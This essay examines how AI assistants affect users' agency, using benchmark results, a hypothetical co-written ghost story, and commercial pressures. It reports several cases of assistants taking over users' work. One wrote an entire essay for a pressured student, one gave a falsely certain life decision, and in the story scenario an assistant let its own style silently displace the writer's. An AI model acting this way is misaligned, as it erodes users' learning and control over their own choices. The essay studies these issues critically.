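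In one conversation, a simulated university student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline for a psychology paper. The assistant first asked for the student's ideas. When the student pressed, it supplied the thesis, the outline and then the whole essay, which it described as "ready to paste in". It later followed a rule about academic honesty by refusing to invent citations, but it had already done the thinking that the assignment was supposed to teach.

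These scores do not measure how often such things happen in ordinary use, because Archiwaranguprok and colleagues told the simulated user to persist and change tactics when the model resisted. Reviewers judged the pressure significant or extreme in 71% of the conversations they sampled. The judge was also one of the ten models tested. It and another GPT-5.6 model ranked first and second for helpful behaviour, so the ranking deserves more caution than the overall pattern. Outside experts thought the example conversations tested the criteria adequately in only 20 of 33 assessments. When several experts rated the same conversations, they agreed least about whether a model had supported learning step by step.

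The researchers tested the models through developer interfaces, which lack the learning modes that some products offer. A student using such a mode might get better help than these scores suggest. OpenAI has also published its own tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec. It reports broad improvement over time and attributes a small part of it to judging older models by newer rules.

### The thirtieth exchange of a story

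Suppose a woman and an assistant are writing a ghost story, taking turns adding passages. Her opening has short sentences, dry jokes and a narrator who never explains his feelings. By the thirtieth exchange, the sentences are long, the jokes have gone, and every scene ends with a reflection. When she asks for the next scene, the assistant compares the recent pages with her opening and finds that the style has changed from hers to its own.

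The assistant could continue, and she would get her scene at once and might like it. But the scene would give the assistant more of its own style to build on. She may not notice the change, just as people who edited AI drafts misjudged how closely the results matched their own style.

The assistant could instead return to short sentences and jokes without mentioning it. This would suit her only if she still wanted the old style, and she may have come to prefer a slower one as the story grew darker. The assistant would also be making another decision about her story without telling her, and the style would change abruptly for no reason she could see.

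The assistant could also tell her that the style has changed and ask which she prefers. "Your opening had short sentences and jokes," it writes. "The recent scenes are mostly my wording, and they're slower and end with a reflection. Should I go back to the earlier style, keep this one, or leave the next scene to you?" She rereads both parts and replies, "Go back, but keep the storm scene slow. He's frightened there." Without asking, the assistant could not have known that she wanted to keep the storm scene as it was.

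Asking takes a minute or two of her time and leaves the choice with her. Because people judge their own style poorly, the assistant should show her a sentence from each part so she can compare them. It should ask at a natural break, such as the end of a scene, and drop the subject if she says she doesn't mind.

HumanAgencyBench tested single replies and ImpactBench stopped after six exchanges, so neither can show whether current assistants would notice the change. A writer can check for it herself by comparing her latest pages with her opening after every few scenes.

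### Paternalism, friction and commercial pressure

An assistant that keeps handing decisions back can be patronising. Anthropic calls paternalism and moralising disrespectful, and does not regard an unhelpful reply as automatically safe. Some evaluations may penalise a model for treating people as adults. In one ImpactBench conversation, a simulated user was choosing between a stable job and a better one in another city. GPT-5.6 Terra first offered a way to compare them. When the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." Archiwaranguprok and colleagues count this reply as taking over the decision.

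However, an adult may reasonably want an opinion. The stronger criticism is that Terra sounded far too certain, as it admitted when the user challenged it. It could still have given the opinion the user asked for by saying that it leaned towards declining because of the housing costs, but that the answer depended on how much the user would miss their family.

Questions also slow people down. Sturgeon and colleagues point out that an experienced user may know a request is ambiguous and still prefer the model's best guess. Many people seem to value speed. According to its release notes, OpenAI shortened one model's thinking time in January 2026 because users preferred faster responses. It later promoted GPT-5.4 as getting work done "with less back and forth".

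An assistant can avoid much of this delay by stating its assumptions at the top of a draft. GPT-5.4 can also show a plan at the start, so the user can redirect it while it works. Questions are most useful when a wrong guess would take a long time to fix. If answering one takes a minute and redoing a draft takes 20, asking saves time on average if the chance of a wrong guess is above 5%. This calculation assumes that the user would notice the wrong guess, and the policy officer might not.

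OpenAI notes that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intent, or what they will do with the answer. It can't tell whether someone who asks for an essay is avoiding an assignment or preparing an example for a class. For the same reason, it shouldn't assume that they want the whole essay written for them. If this matters to the response, the assistant can ask.

An employer can also decide this in advance, because Anthropic lets companies that build on Claude change many of its defaults. The grants team could instruct Claude to ask trainees for their assessment before giving its own. The team should test whether the instruction works over a whole session. Sturgeon and colleagues found that one Claude model asked far fewer clarifying questions after almost any addition to the request, even a word limit.

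Commercial pressure may be the hardest of these problems to solve. Anthropic describes Claude as central to its commercial success, and a user who dislikes being asked questions can switch to a rival assistant. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that incentives may also discourage developers from building models that consistently refuse close relationships with users. Schools and employers that pay for an assistant create some pressure the other way, because they have reason to want people who can still work without it.

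Outsiders can't easily check whether a company trains its models for users' long-term benefit, but they can measure what happens to the users. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes taking a baseline and then testing whether repeated help leaves people more, equally or less able to act on their own. A developer could give volunteers a short unaided test when they start using an assistant and again six months later, and randomly assign some of them to a version that asks for their view before it drafts.
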